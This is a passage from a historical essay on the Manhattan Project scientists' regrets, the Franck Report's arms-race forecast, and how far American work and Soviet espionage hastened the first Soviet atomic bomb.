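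Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, Compton gave it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, and Nichols gave it to Groves, who did not send it to Stimson's office until August. An assistant filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it.

It would probably have made little difference if they had. On 1 June the Interim Committee, which Stimson had set up to advise on atomic policy, had already recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible. Szilard may not have expected to change the government's course. He wrote that it would matter if many scientists went on record against the bomb's use on moral grounds. Many did, though the public could not read the record until years later.

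### The Chicago poll

While Szilard was collecting signatures, Compton asked Farrington Daniels, the new director of the Met Lab, to find out what its scientists thought. On 12 July Daniels asked 150 of them to choose among five courses of action. Compton and Daniels published the results in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1948.

| Course | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bombs in whatever way would best bring a prompt surrender at the lowest cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
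| Give a "military demonstration" in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Give a public experimental demonstration, but make no military use of the bombs | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bombs as secret as possible and don't use them in this war | 3 | 2% |

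The dispute is about the most popular answer, a "military demonstration in Japan", which could mean an explosion over an empty area, an attack on a naval base, or the destruction of one city as a warning to the rest. If it meant an attack, 61% voted for attacking Japan straight away, but if it meant a harmless display, 83% wanted some kind of demonstration first.

Compton wrote in his memoir that 87% had voted for military use, at least if other means failed. The first three rows add up to that figure, but it combines people who wanted to use the bomb immediately with people who wanted to invite Japanese observers to America first. Opponents of the Hiroshima bombing can't cite the poll as a vote against using the bomb either, because only 13% rejected military use outright.

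Daniels also polled only scientists in Chicago, where the urgent work was over and people had time to talk about politics. Scientists at Los Alamos were still rushing to assemble the bombs and might have voted differently. The poll does show that very few of the Chicago scientists wanted to keep the bomb secret and unused, and that most wanted Japan to have another chance to surrender before its full use.

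### Einstein, and people who had no regrets

Einstein began to worry about the outcome before Hiroshima. Byers writes that in 1944 Einstein learned that Bohr had failed to persuade Roosevelt and Churchill to approach the Soviet Union about international control. Einstein suggested that he and Bohr write directly to leading scientists in the main countries. Bohr thought they should respect wartime security, and nothing came of the suggestion.

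Einstein's best-known statement of regret is his remark to *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail to build a bomb. The article's headline was "The Man Who Started It All" (Lipscombe 2019, *Einstein Feared a Nazi Atom Bomb*). In 1952 Einstein told the Japanese magazine *Kaizō* that he had known how dangerous the bomb would be but had seen no alternative, because the Germans were probably working on it with every prospect of success.

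Two years later Einstein went further. The chemist Linus Pauling wrote in his diary that Einstein had called signing the letter the one great mistake of his life, but had added that the danger of a German bomb gave some justification for it. People often quote only the first half. According to the note, Einstein also said that the letter recommended making atomic bombs, which it did not. By then he may have accepted the popular story about his importance.

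Others thought the work had been right. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, says in *Day After Trinity* that Oppenheimer built the bomb because he thought it necessary to save Western civilisation. Compton defended both building and using the bomb. In 1946 he proposed a world police force armed with atomic bombs and called it a duty to set one up before the American monopoly ended. He also recorded that Groves, when asked whether he put the United States above mankind, said mankind came first but asked Compton to name an agency that could serve it better than the United States.

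Szilard was harder to classify. Looking back on his years with Fermi, he wrote that if the nation owed them gratitude, "and it may not", it was for having stuck it out together as long as necessary. Byers (2002) quotes the line in *Fermi and Szilard* and notes that the two men ended up on opposite sides over using the bomb.

### Three kinds of regret

The table sorts the scientists' statements by whether the speaker wished that things had turned out differently, thought that a decision was wrong on the evidence available at the time, or objected to how the government used the bomb. A dash means that the answer is unclear from the statements described here.

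| Person | Wished for a different outcome | Thought a decision wrong on the evidence then available | Objected to the bomb's use on Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein | Yes | Partly, by 1954 | – |
| Rotblat | Yes | Yes, about continuing after Germany gave up | Yes |
| Wilson | – | Yes, about staying in 1945 | He had wanted a demonstration |
| Feynman | – | Partly: he had not asked whether his reason still held | – |
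| Szilard | – | No | Yes |
| Teller | – | Only about not circulating the petition | Yes, without a warning |
| Compton | No | No | No |

Most of this regret is poor evidence that the scientists should not have started. Einstein spoke to *Newsweek* with hindsight, so his remark doesn't count against his decision in 1939. Objections to Hiroshima don't settle the question either, since Szilard wanted a bomb to deter Hitler but opposed dropping it on Japan.

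Only the middle column bears directly on whether the scientists judged the danger badly, and nearly everything in it concerns 1944 and 1945. Wilson and Rotblat thought that the case for the work had lapsed and that people should have noticed, but they did not claim that they should have known better than to begin. Some physicists did refuse to join the wartime project at the outset. Marnham, in *Shadow of the Bomb*, names Max Born and Lise Meitner. Their refusal does not show that they thought the Germans were harmless, since they may have refused to make weapons on principle.

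These statements are harder to use as evidence because they rely on memory. Rotblat, Wilson and Feynman spoke more than thirty-five years later, after an arms race had made the bomb look far worse than it did to most people in 1945. People who defended the work also had reasons to remember it as necessary. The petition and the poll are better evidence of what scientists thought at the time, but they dealt with using the bomb on Japan, not with whether the project should have stopped once Germany was no longer a threat.

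Despite his remorse, Rotblat wrote in 1985 that he could not guarantee he would behave differently if a similar situation arose, because people seem to abandon their morality once a war begins. He concluded that the important thing was to prevent such a situation from arising.

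## The Franck Report's forecast of an arms race

In June 1945, seven scientists at the Met Lab wrote *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) about what would follow if the United States dropped the bomb on Japan without warning. The report predicted a nuclear arms race, estimated how long the American lead would last, and argued that only international control could prevent the race. Its forecast includes reasons and rough dates, so it is easier to check than most of Szilard's.

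James Franck chaired the committee. Its other members were Szilard, Donald Hughes, J. J. Nickson, Eugene Rabinowitch, Glenn Seaborg and J. C. Stearns. Rabinowitch drafted the text and later wrote that Franck and Szilard were responsible for its emphasis on not using the bomb against Japan.

### Warnings in 1944

Bohr had given a similar warning a year earlier. He urged American and British leaders to consider sharing the technology with other countries, including the Soviet Union, as a basis for international control. According to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, he was aware that the Russians had known about the project since 1942 and was convinced that they would do everything they could to catch up. If he was right, secrecy could not preserve the monopoly for long.

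Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, helped Bohr to reach Roosevelt. Byers writes that Roosevelt listened sympathetically but wanted to know what Churchill thought, and that Churchill angrily rejected the idea when Bohr met him in London. On 18 September 1944 the two leaders met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, and agreed in writing that the world should not be told about the bomb as a step towards international control. They also agreed that enquiries should be made into Bohr's activities (*The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, 1944, reproduced by the Atomic Archive). Four days later Roosevelt summoned Bush to the White House. Bush noted in *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944) that the President professed not to know what Frankfurter had been talking about.

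Bush suspected that Roosevelt wanted Britain and America to keep the bomb to themselves and use it to control the peace. He feared this would push the Soviets into an extraordinary effort to build their own. On 30 September he and Conant sent Stimson a memorandum, which the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control* summarises. They thought the Soviet Union could have a bomb in three or four years. To prevent a race, they proposed a free exchange of scientific information under an international body with access to every nuclear laboratory, factory and military site in the world. Neither Bush nor Stimson passed the proposal on to Roosevelt.

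In October Bush wrote to Conant about long-term controls on biological weapons. Restricted Data's *Biological warfare vannevar bushs entering wedge* (2012) explains that the two men could work openly on that problem and secretly hoped to use it as a test case for controls on the bomb.

In November 1944, a Met Lab committee under Zay Jeffries, a metallurgist from General Electric, reported on the future of nuclear research. The Jeffries report dealt mostly with science and industry, but it also warned that a technical lead could not give any nation lasting security and called for an international administration with police powers. Franck and Fermi were both on the committee, but seven months later they supported opposite advice about using the bomb.

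### The committee's reasoning

The Franck Report first considered whether the United States could keep its nuclear knowledge secret. The British already knew the basic science, and the French could quickly catch up. Soviet physicists had understood the main facts in 1940 and could retrace the American work within a few years, whatever the Americans concealed. Secrecy would be harder in peacetime, because the project's scientists would scatter to universities and continue related work.

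The United States could not monopolize uranium either. Friendly countries controlled the largest known deposits but not the old Czech mines, and the Soviet Union was already mining radium, which occurs in uranium ore. The committee thought it very unlikely that the Soviet Union, with a fifth of the world's land, had no large deposits.

The Franck Report said that American industry could build more and better bombs than any other country's, but that a rival expecting to lose a long arms race might decide to strike first. The rival could hide bombs in American cities and set them off at the same time. The committee thought the attacker had a greater advantage in nuclear war than in any other kind of war.

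The United States was especially exposed because so much of its industry and population was in a few large cities. The committee expected that in ten years a bomb with 20 kilograms of active material would have the force of 20,000 tons of TNT and destroy about three square miles. An attacker with ten tons of active material could make 500 such bombs. The committee cautiously assumed that these would devastate at least 500 square miles, and said an attacker could easily pick a hundred blocks of five square miles whose loss would be "a staggering blow to the nation". Without an international agreement, it saw no protection except scattering factories and people so widely that no such attack would be worthwhile.

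The argument against bombing Japan rested on trust. Every country had reason to dread nuclear war, including the Soviet Union, so the committee thought that only mistrust could prevent an agreement. Other countries would find it hard to believe that the United States wanted to abolish a weapon that it had built in secret and suddenly dropped on a city. An Army censor blotted out one sentence on this subject. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report*, later examined the original and found that the committee feared other nations might regard the United States as "a nascent Germany". (He is unsure only of the word "nascent".)

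### The demonstration and the fallbacks

The committee's best-known proposal was to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of all the United Nations. But its advice depended on two other questions, as the table shows.

| What the government expects | The committee's advice |
|---|---|
| International control is achievable | Demonstrate the bomb. Use it on Japan only if the United Nations and the American public approve, perhaps after an ultimatum to surrender or evacuate a region. |
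| Control is unlikely, but the public will pay for more research without a demonstration | Neither use nor demonstrate the bomb yet. Delay the race and increase the American lead. |
| Control is unlikely, and the money depends on a demonstration | Waiting may be a mistake, since leaks could start the race while American work stagnates. |

Under the second option, the United States would have secretly prepared for an arms race it considered inevitable. The committee hoped that rivals would join the race reluctantly if they did not know whether the bomb worked. Few of its colleagues seem to have liked the idea. In a poll of 150 Chicago scientists a month later, only three wanted to keep the bomb secret and unused. The committee did not know how much Soviet spies had already learned, so it probably overestimated what secrecy could achieve.

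The Franck Report suggested two methods of international control. An international board could ration uranium ore so that no country got enough for large-scale isotope separation, but this would also prevent nuclear power. Alternatively, the board could allow unlimited production and keep track of every pound of uranium. Countries might also have to dilute their bomb material with other isotopes, so that anyone who broke the agreement would need time to purify it. The committee insisted on real inspection because no nation could risk its existence by trusting another to keep a signed agreement.

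Officials had already discussed a demonstration over lunch at the Interim Committee's meeting on 31 May. They rejected it, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, because the bomb might fail, the Japanese might shoot down the aircraft or bring prisoners of war to the site, and even a successful explosion might not impress them. These objections were serious if the aim was to end the war, but less so if it was to persuade the Soviet Union and other countries to accept controls. A failed test in front of foreign delegates would still have been embarrassing.

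A demonstration would also have used one of only two bombs ready in early August. Byers thinks there was time to try a demonstration before the planned invasion of Japan on 1 November. Szilard said in his 1960 interview that a demonstration was not the real issue. He considered it just as immoral to end a war by threatening violence as by using it, and thought the United States should have negotiated.

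### Estimates of the American lead

The Franck Report estimated that other nations would need three or four years after the first demonstration to overcome the existing American lead, and eight to ten years to draw level if the Americans kept working hard. This was close to Bush and Conant's estimate. Groves thought the Soviets would need twenty years. The industrialists who advised the Interim Committee on 1 June gave estimates of three to ten years.

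| Source of the estimate | Years to a rival's first bomb | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant, September 1944 | 3–4 | 1947–1948 |
| Franck and colleagues, June 1945 | 3–4 | 1948–1949 |
| Industrialists, June 1945 | 3–10 | 1948–1955 |
| Groves, 1945 | 20 | 1965 |
| First Soviet test | 4, counting from Hiroshima | August 1949 |

Groves relied heavily on controlling the ore. Wellerstein writes that Groves considered this even more important to an American monopoly than secrecy, and that he went to great lengths to control the world's thorium as well. Groves also had a different view of the lead's purpose. He argued in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945) that if the United States stayed ahead, it would be much safer and world peace much more likely. A twenty-year lead would have made that policy attractive. Robert Patterson, the acting secretary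 of war, told Truman in *Proposed Action for Control of Atomic Bombs* in September 1945 that the monopoly would last no more than twenty years.

The scientists' estimate was much better, though partly by luck. They based it on what Soviet physicists could work out for themselves, but the Soviet project also had information stolen from the United States.

### Forecasts and outcomes

| Forecast | Outcome |
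|---|---|
| Other countries may have the bomb within ten years. | Correct. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949 and Britain in 1952. France followed in 1960 and China in 1964. |
| The West cannot corner the uranium. | Correct. |
| Without international control, an arms race is certain. | Both happened: negotiations failed and the race followed. |
| A bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT is possible in ten years. | Too cautious. The Nagasaki bomb was slightly more powerful, two months later. |
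| A new process will provide a large stockpile in five or six years. | The stockpile came, but mainly from more plants of the wartime kinds. |
| Americans may not support the first use of such a weapon. | Wrong at the time. In a Gallup poll that August, 85% approved of the bombing. |
| Dispersal is the only effective protection without an agreement. | The United States dispersed little and relied on the threat of retaliation. |

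The committee was right that the bomb would spread, but a country's scientific knowledge was a poor guide to how soon it would build one. British scientists knew far more about the American project in 1945 than Soviet scientists were supposed to, yet Britain took three years longer than the Soviet Union. France had some of the best nuclear physicists before the war and took more than fourteen years. As in wartime Germany and Japan, scientific knowledge was not enough without a government willing to pay for the factories.

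Ord reports that the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore by the end of the war. But low-grade ore is too common for anyone to control for long. The Soviets also found uranium in Germany, which let them start their first plutonium reactor about a year earlier.

The new process was breeding, in which a reactor turns ordinary uranium or thorium into more bomb material than it consumes. The committee thought the United States was about to master it. This mattered to the case for waiting, because the delay was supposed to leave the United States with a large, cheaply produced stockpile.

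The committee's worst mistake about the weapon itself was to say little or nothing about the hydrogen bomb. It described the new weapon as a million times more destructive than the German V-2 rocket, which carried about a ton of explosive. Wellerstein thinks the censor changed "million" to "thousand" because the larger number hinted at a hydrogen bomb. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb equal to 15 million tons of TNT, about 750 times as powerful as the bomb the committee had expected in ten years. Scattering a city's factories over a few dozen miles offers little protection against such a weapon. The committee also gave the area of the United States as six million square miles, roughly twice the true figure, which made dispersal look easier than it was.

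Nobody has launched the sudden attack that the committee feared. It doubted that retaliation would be much protection, partly because aircraft would have to deliver the American bombs. It did not foresee missiles on submarines, which an enemy could not easily destroy in a first strike. The committee may still have been right that the danger was great, since the absence of an attack does not show that the risk was small.

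The prediction that rivals would catch up in eight to ten years is too vague to judge because the committee did not say how to measure equality. By the end of 1955, the Soviet Union had tested a true hydrogen bomb, three years after the United States. But it had only about a tenth as many warheads as the United States, and did not match the American total until the late 1970s.

### The report in Washington

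Franck travelled to Washington to deliver the report, and Compton sent it to Stimson on 12 June with a covering memorandum. Burr (2005), in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, writes that Compton had doubts about the recommendations but urged Stimson to study them, whereas Byers thinks that Compton meant to neutralise the report. Compton assured Stimson that the Scientific Panel, four physicists who advised the Interim Committee, would respond within days. He also complained that the report ignored the American lives that the bomb might save and the danger that the world would have no adequate warning of nuclear war if nobody used it. He was wrong about the lives, because Franck's committee mentions saving them and argues that a loss of trust might outweigh this benefit. The committee had also proposed a demonstration as the warning.

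The panel of Compton, Lawrence, Oppenheimer and Fermi replied on 16 June in less than two pages, titled *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). They reported that scientists disagreed about the bomb's use, but they themselves could not think of a demonstration likely to end the war and favoured direct military use. They also recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb beforehand and asking how they could cooperate. Although they had given military advice, they disclaimed any special competence in political or military problems.

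On 21 June the Interim Committee reaffirmed its recommendation to use the bomb at the earliest opportunity. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) says that Stimson never saw the report, but his assistant George Harrison summarised its main arguments for him on 26 June. The next day Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the Navy and a member of the Interim Committee, dissented and asked for a preliminary warning to Japan.

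The Interim Committee accepted the idea of telling Stalin about the bomb. At the Potsdam conference on 24 July, Truman told him only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. He left out the committee's suggestion of future talks on control. Stalin already knew about the bomb from his spies.

Rabinowitch asked the Army to declassify the report in January 1946, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published a censored version that May. Some of the cuts were purely political. For example, the censor removed the statement that the way the United States revealed the bomb might be of "fateful importance", although how it had done so was already public knowledge.

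### Why the forecast changed so little

The report came late. Franck and his colleagues signed it ten days after the Interim Committee had recommended using the bomb and five weeks before the first test. They may not have known about the recommendation. The museum says Compton had reported it to the Met Lab, but Byers thinks Compton told the lab's senior staff about the committee without telling them what it would advise.

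Secrecy made it hard to build support. The younger scientists at the Met Lab held discussions despite Army orders to meet only in twos and threes, and many did not know that Franck and Szilard were working on the same questions. Nobody could appeal to Congress or the newspapers. The committee therefore depended on Compton, who disagreed with it, to present its views to the government. Unlike the panel that answered it, the committee had no seat at the meetings where officials discussed the bomb.

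But lack of access explains only part of the failure, because senior officials had already heard the forecast. Bush and Conant sat on the Interim Committee and had predicted the arms race themselves nine months earlier. Stimson told the committee on 31 May that the bomb might be "a Frankenstein which would eat us up". These men did not conclude that the United States should refrain from using the bomb on Japan. Byrnes wanted to continue research and production as fast as possible, and the committee tentatively decided that the country should maintain nuclear superiority while it sought political agreements.

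So Franck and colleagues had to convince the government both that bombing a city without warning would make the arms race worse and that this outweighed the chance of ending the war at once. They did not have to convince it that other countries would get the bomb. The forecast supported the claim about the arms race only indirectly, and weighing that harm against the chance of ending the war was a matter of values as well as prediction. A reader could therefore have accepted every date in the report and still approved the attack on Hiroshima.

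### Did unannounced use make the race worse?

Franck and colleagues argued that bombing Japan would worsen the arms race by revealing that the bomb worked and by destroying trust. Only the loss of trust favours a demonstration over an attack, because a successful explosion on a barren island would also have shown every government that the bomb worked. The Soviet Union greatly expanded its project after Hiroshima, but it might have done the same after a demonstration.

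It is harder to say whether trust would have made the difference. The committee was right only if the Soviet government would have been willing to accept inspectors had the United States not bombed Japan. At Potsdam, Stimson came to doubt that any control body could work with a state that relied on secret police. Years of American secrecy towards an ally had also damaged trust, and Truman's brief remark to Stalin did little to repair it. The United States could have followed the panel's advice, told the Soviets in good time and still bombed Japan, so it is difficult to separate the effects of the secrecy from those of the bombing.

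According to Burr, the historian Martin Sherwin noticed that the Franck committee and Truman's advisers both expected an atomic attack on Japan to shock the Russians. The committee thought the shock would ruin the chance of an agreement, while the advisers thought it would make the Soviets easier to deal with. When Grace asked Wellerstein whether sparing Japan would probably have helped to prevent an arms race, he praised the scientists' foresight but did not answer the question. No later event has confirmed the committee's claim. Probably only Soviet records could do so, by showing that Stalin was seriously considering inspection before Hiroshima and changed his mind because of the bombing.

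Teller took the opposite view in a July 1945 letter to Szilard, in which he declined to circulate the petition. He argued that the only hope was to let people know the facts, and that using the bomb in combat might be the best way to convince them that another war would be fatal. The panel reported that some of its colleagues held the same opinion and cared more about preventing war than about eliminating one weapon. Szilard himself had told Bush something similar in January 1944.

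The shock did not stop governments from building bombs, so Teller's argument fails if "restraint" means small arsenals. The argument is stronger if restraint means not using the bombs. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, and photographs and survivors' accounts from the two cities may have contributed to that as a crater on an empty island could not have. Fear of retaliation may also explain why no country has used one. Franck and colleagues were mainly predicting how many weapons countries would build, while Teller was hoping to influence whether they went to war, so Hiroshima could have made the arms race worse and nuclear war less likely.

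## Whether the American bomb hastened the Soviet one

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years and three weeks after Hiroshima. The American project could have brought that date forward in several ways. Spies passed on its results, Hiroshima proved that a bomb worked, and the Smyth Report publicly described roughly how the Americans had made theirs. The American bomb also gave Stalin a strong reason to want his own.

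The historian David Holloway wrote the standard account, *Stalin and the Bomb*, which Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995) summarises. He finished the book before the Russian government released most of its documents. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), he says the newer material would change some things but not the fundamental story.

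### What the spies sent

In the autumn of 1941 John Cairncross, a British minister's private secretary with access to top-secret war files, gave Soviet intelligence a summary of the MAUD report. Ord thinks Moscow therefore had the British results about as early as the American scientists did. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who had joined the British programme that May, sent more valuable material, first from Britain and then from Los Alamos. By 1944 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, was reviewing a single batch of about 3,000 pages.

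The table combines Ord's dates with Holloway's account of what followed.

| Date | What reached Moscow | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1941 | A summary of the MAUD report | Nothing for about a year |
| Early 1942 | News that the United States, Britain and Germany were all working on a bomb | Helped to bring about a small research project that September |
| March 1943 | Reactors can run on natural uranium, and they make plutonium | Showed Soviet physicists a route that did not need isotope separation |
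| 1944–1945 | Fuchs's reports on how plutonium behaves | Warned the Soviet designers of a problem they had no samples to discover |
| February 1945 | The United States and Britain were buying up the world's uranium | Gave Moscow evidence that its allies were working against it |
| October 1945 | A detailed description of the American plutonium bomb | Became the basis of the first Soviet bomb |

The first row is surprising, since the MAUD report had persuaded the British government to build a bomb. But German troops were advancing on Moscow, and the Soviet Union could not spare much for a weapon that was years away. Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, also distrusted his British agents because their information seemed too good to be true.

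According to Holloway, a separate report about German work on a bomb then reached Stalin, who signed a directive on 28 September 1942 to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible. Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb geographies* gives more weight to the reports about Britain and the United States. If Holloway is right, exaggerated fear of Germany helped start the Soviet project as well as the American one.

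When officials showed Kurchatov the MAUD report that autumn, he judged a bomb much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought. Yet in an unpublished 1941 paper, Khariton and Zeldovich had used Peierls's published theory to calculate a critical mass of 10 kilograms, about the same as the MAUD Committee's figure. Soviet physicists already had the most important number but lacked the British experiments and factory design.

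The project still grew slowly, from about 50 people in 1943 to at most 1,000 in early 1945, by Holloway's estimate. That May, Beria and Kurchatov asked Stalin for another 400 people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Soviet agents had reported that the Americans would test a bomb in July, but one intelligence officer recalled that Beria suspected a trick to make the Soviet Union waste enormous sums. For almost four years, the Soviet government did little with the excellent information its spies supplied.

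### The decree of August 1945

Two weeks after Hiroshima, on 20 August, Stalin signed an order that made the bomb a national priority. The order (Soviet State Defense Committee, 1945) put a nine-man Special Committee under Beria in charge of all the work, from research to "the development and production of an atomic bomb". It also created a directorate to run the laboratories and factories, and barred other organisations from asking about them without permission. The Special Committee was to look for uranium at home and exploit deposits abroad, including in Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia, and Beria was to organise more spying on the uranium industry and atomic bombs.

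In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and spare no expense. By 1951, according to official figures that Holloway cites, more than 600,000 people were involved in the project. This was a very large commitment after a war that had killed some 26 or 27 million Soviet citizens and devastated the west of the country.

Ord emphasises that Hiroshima proved money spent on building a bomb would not be wasted. Holloway emphasises Stalin's fear that the United States would use its monopoly to shape the peace, though he thinks Stalin did not expect an American attack. Three Soviet officials at the Potsdam conference in July recalled that Stalin wanted to speed up the Soviet project even before Hiroshima. The New York Review of Books is wary of another man's story that he overheard Stalin sending an order to do so, because the man's book contains many serious errors.

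The history of the hydrogen bomb helps to show whether the Soviet Union was responding to proof that a weapon worked or to fear that the Americans would build it. In the summer of 1949 Soviet physicists concluded that a hydrogen bomb was probably possible and recommended going ahead. Beria did nothing because he was preoccupied with the first atomic test. On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that the United States would develop a hydrogen bomb. Beria at once asked for draft decrees, and Stalin signed them within about a month. Nobody had yet shown that such a bomb would work, and the Americans did not test one until 1952. An American decision was therefore enough to start a large Soviet effort without proof, although Stalin had already seen the Americans succeed with the atomic bomb, which had also seemed improbable.

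Hiroshima was probably what led the Soviet Union to speed up its bomb program in 1945, because it proved that the weapon worked and made Soviet leaders fear it. Better security might have kept Klaus Fuchs, who passed secrets to the Soviets, out of Los Alamos, but it could not have hidden the bombing.

### The Smyth Report

The United States published the Smyth Report eight days before Stalin signed the decree. A railway press in Moscow soon published a Russian translation, *Atomnai︠a︡ ėnergii︠a︡ dli︠a︡ voennykh t︠s︡eleĭ* (Smyth 1946). The report described how the Americans had separated isotopes, built reactors and made plutonium, but omitted the method of detonating the plutonium bomb.

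Ord thinks the report was of relatively little use to the Soviet project, which already had much of the information. It mainly confirmed what the spies had sent, which was still of some use to a government that distrusted its own agents. The first edition also mentioned that some fission products absorb neutrons and can nearly stop a reactor. The Americans removed this sentence from the second edition, and Soviet readers who compared the two realised from the deletion that the problem was important.

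The report added so little largely because spies had already supplied much of the same information. Without the spies, the Soviet project would have learned from the report which methods worked and avoided trying several that didn't. Because spying and publication partly duplicated each other, removing either one would have made less difference than removing both.

### One to two years

The usual estimate is that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. It dates back to at least November 1950, when *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* reported that Gordon Dean, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, had given this figure for Fuchs's spying. Dean could hardly have checked it against Soviet records.

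The historian Richard Rhodes, whom Ord cites, estimates that the Soviet Union saved two years. He reasons mainly that it learned of the plutonium route in March 1943 and would otherwise have learned of it about 29 months later, in August 1945. But Kurchatov had few people and very little uranium in those years, so he could not have used the whole head start, and the bomb may have come less than two years sooner.

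Holloway's book gives a slightly larger estimate of the time saved by stolen information. According to Carnegie Quarterly's summary, Soviet scientists working without it could probably have had a bomb ready in 1951 or 1952, two or three years later than they did. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes a 1946 forecast, based on factors such as scientific talent and access to uranium, that also pointed to about 1951.

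The shortage of uranium is the main reason to think that spying saved less time. In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get enough. Soviet scientists had found only about 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany, though this saved a year on the first reactor. The Soviet Union did not find the very large deposits in the Erzgebirge, the mountains in its zone of Germany, until 1946. About half of the 600,000 people in the 1951 figures were mining or looking for uranium.

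Making plutonium was slow too. Kurchatov first promised a bomb in 1947, but technical problems shut down the first production reactor for a year. The Soviets took 32 months to get from their first experimental reactor, in December 1946, to their first test. The Americans had taken 31 months, even though they also had to invent the bomb in that time. If the supply of plutonium determined the date of the Soviet test, having the American design in 1945 may only have let the designers finish their part early.

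The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the Soviet Union had to build its plants in a ruined country and might have taken much longer without American information. The best reason to expect a longer delay is Fuchs's warning that plutonium made in a reactor tends to start reacting too early. The Smyth Report did not contain the solution. Soviet physicists could not have discovered the problem by experiment until they had their own plutonium, and by then they might have spent years designing a bomb that would not work.

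The Soviets could have fallen back on uranium-235, which needs a much simpler bomb. Holloway thinks they would have tested a uranium bomb first if the material had been available, but their plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. That date fits his estimate of a bomb in 1951 or 1952, though without the American design they might have put more effort into enrichment and produced the material sooner.

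### Soviet physicists and German help

After the Cold War, Russians argued bitterly about how much time espionage had saved the Soviet bomb project. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* explains that they were also arguing about whether Russia could do original science or must always borrow from the West. Former intelligence officers and physicists both had reputations to protect. *The Khariton version* (Khariton and Smirnov, 1993) rejects the claim that spies rather than physicists were responsible for the first Soviet bomb.

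Khariton, who directed the Soviet weapons laboratory, nevertheless told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose to copy the American design because they were under pressure to work quickly. This doesn't contradict his defence of the physicists, since people who could have designed a bomb themselves could still save time by copying one. The physicists also had to repeat much of the work, because Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues about the spying. He gained a great reputation for scientific intuition by suggesting promising ideas at meetings, which the others then investigated independently.

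The Soviet Union also got scientists and uranium from defeated Germany. The CIA's *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program* argued that the Soviet Union had too few scientists and facilities in 1945 for an adequate independent programme, and brought in Germans to fill the gap. Pavel Oleynikov, a Russian nuclear specialist quoted in The Moscow Times (2019), gave the Germans less credit. He said the Soviets did not need them but certainly got the bomb faster with their help. The Soviet Union could have used both the scientists and the uranium even if the United States had never built a bomb.

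The Americans also tried to hinder the Soviet project. Groves had a German uranium-metal plant bombed before the Soviets could take it, and American troops removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from territory due to become part of the Soviet zone, ten times as much as Soviet scientists found. The removal may have delayed the Soviet project considerably at the start, until the mines in the Erzgebirge made up for the loss. An estimate of how much the American project hastened the Soviet one should subtract this delay.

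### A Soviet bomb without an American one

The estimate of 1951 or 1952 assumes that the Soviets had no spies in the American project but that the United States still bombed Hiroshima. Without the American project, Stalin would also have lacked the proof that a bomb could work, the Smyth Report and the fear of an American monopoly. In the spring of 1945 his own project was still mostly laboratory work, and he had expensive plans for rebuilding the country.

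Stalin would probably have wanted a bomb eventually. Holloway says Stalin expected another great war in twenty or thirty years and invested heavily in rockets, radar and jet aircraft to prepare for it. Even without an American project, Soviet spies could have stolen secrets from the British one, and Stalin could have wanted to match it.

The Soviet crash programme took four years with stolen information, and Holloway estimates it would have taken six or seven without it. As a rough illustration, if there had been no American project and Stalin had started a crash programme in 1950, the Soviet bomb would have come in 1956 or 1957. The starting year is a guess, and a British success or a quarrel over Germany could have led him to start earlier. But the American project probably hastened the Soviet bomb by more than the one or two years that people usually attribute to spying, because it also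 gave Stalin his reason to hurry.

More openness towards Stalin might not have changed this. Holloway began his book sympathetic to Bohr's hope that an early approach could lead to cooperation, but changed his mind while writing it. He now thinks that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever Truman told him, though frankness at Potsdam might have left less bitterness.

A project that began as protection against Germany thus helped to arm the next rival of the United States. The worked example of the race with Germany left out this harm, which was hard to foresee in March 1940, when Frisch and Peierls were worried about Germany learning of their idea. Within two years Moscow had a summary of the MAUD report, which grew out of their idea. The secrecy was meant to stop Germany, which seems to have learned little through spying.

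By 1944, when Bohr took his warning to Roosevelt and Churchill, it was easier to see that the American project would probably speed up the Soviet one. Anyone who wanted to continue the project after the German threat had faded had to take that into account.

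## Whether it was safer that the United States had the bomb first

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, from July 1945 to August 1949. In that time it destroyed two cities, did not attack the Soviet Union, and offered to put its bombs under international control. Whether this was safer depends on what would have happened otherwise. Another country might have got the bomb first, several might have got it at about the same time, or nobody might have had it until the 1950s.

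### Preventive war

A country with the only atomic bombs can attack a rival without fear of nuclear retaliation. Many Americans and some Britons wanted the United States to use this advantage while it lasted. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists the air force generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay among them. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to drop atomic bombs on Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted international control.

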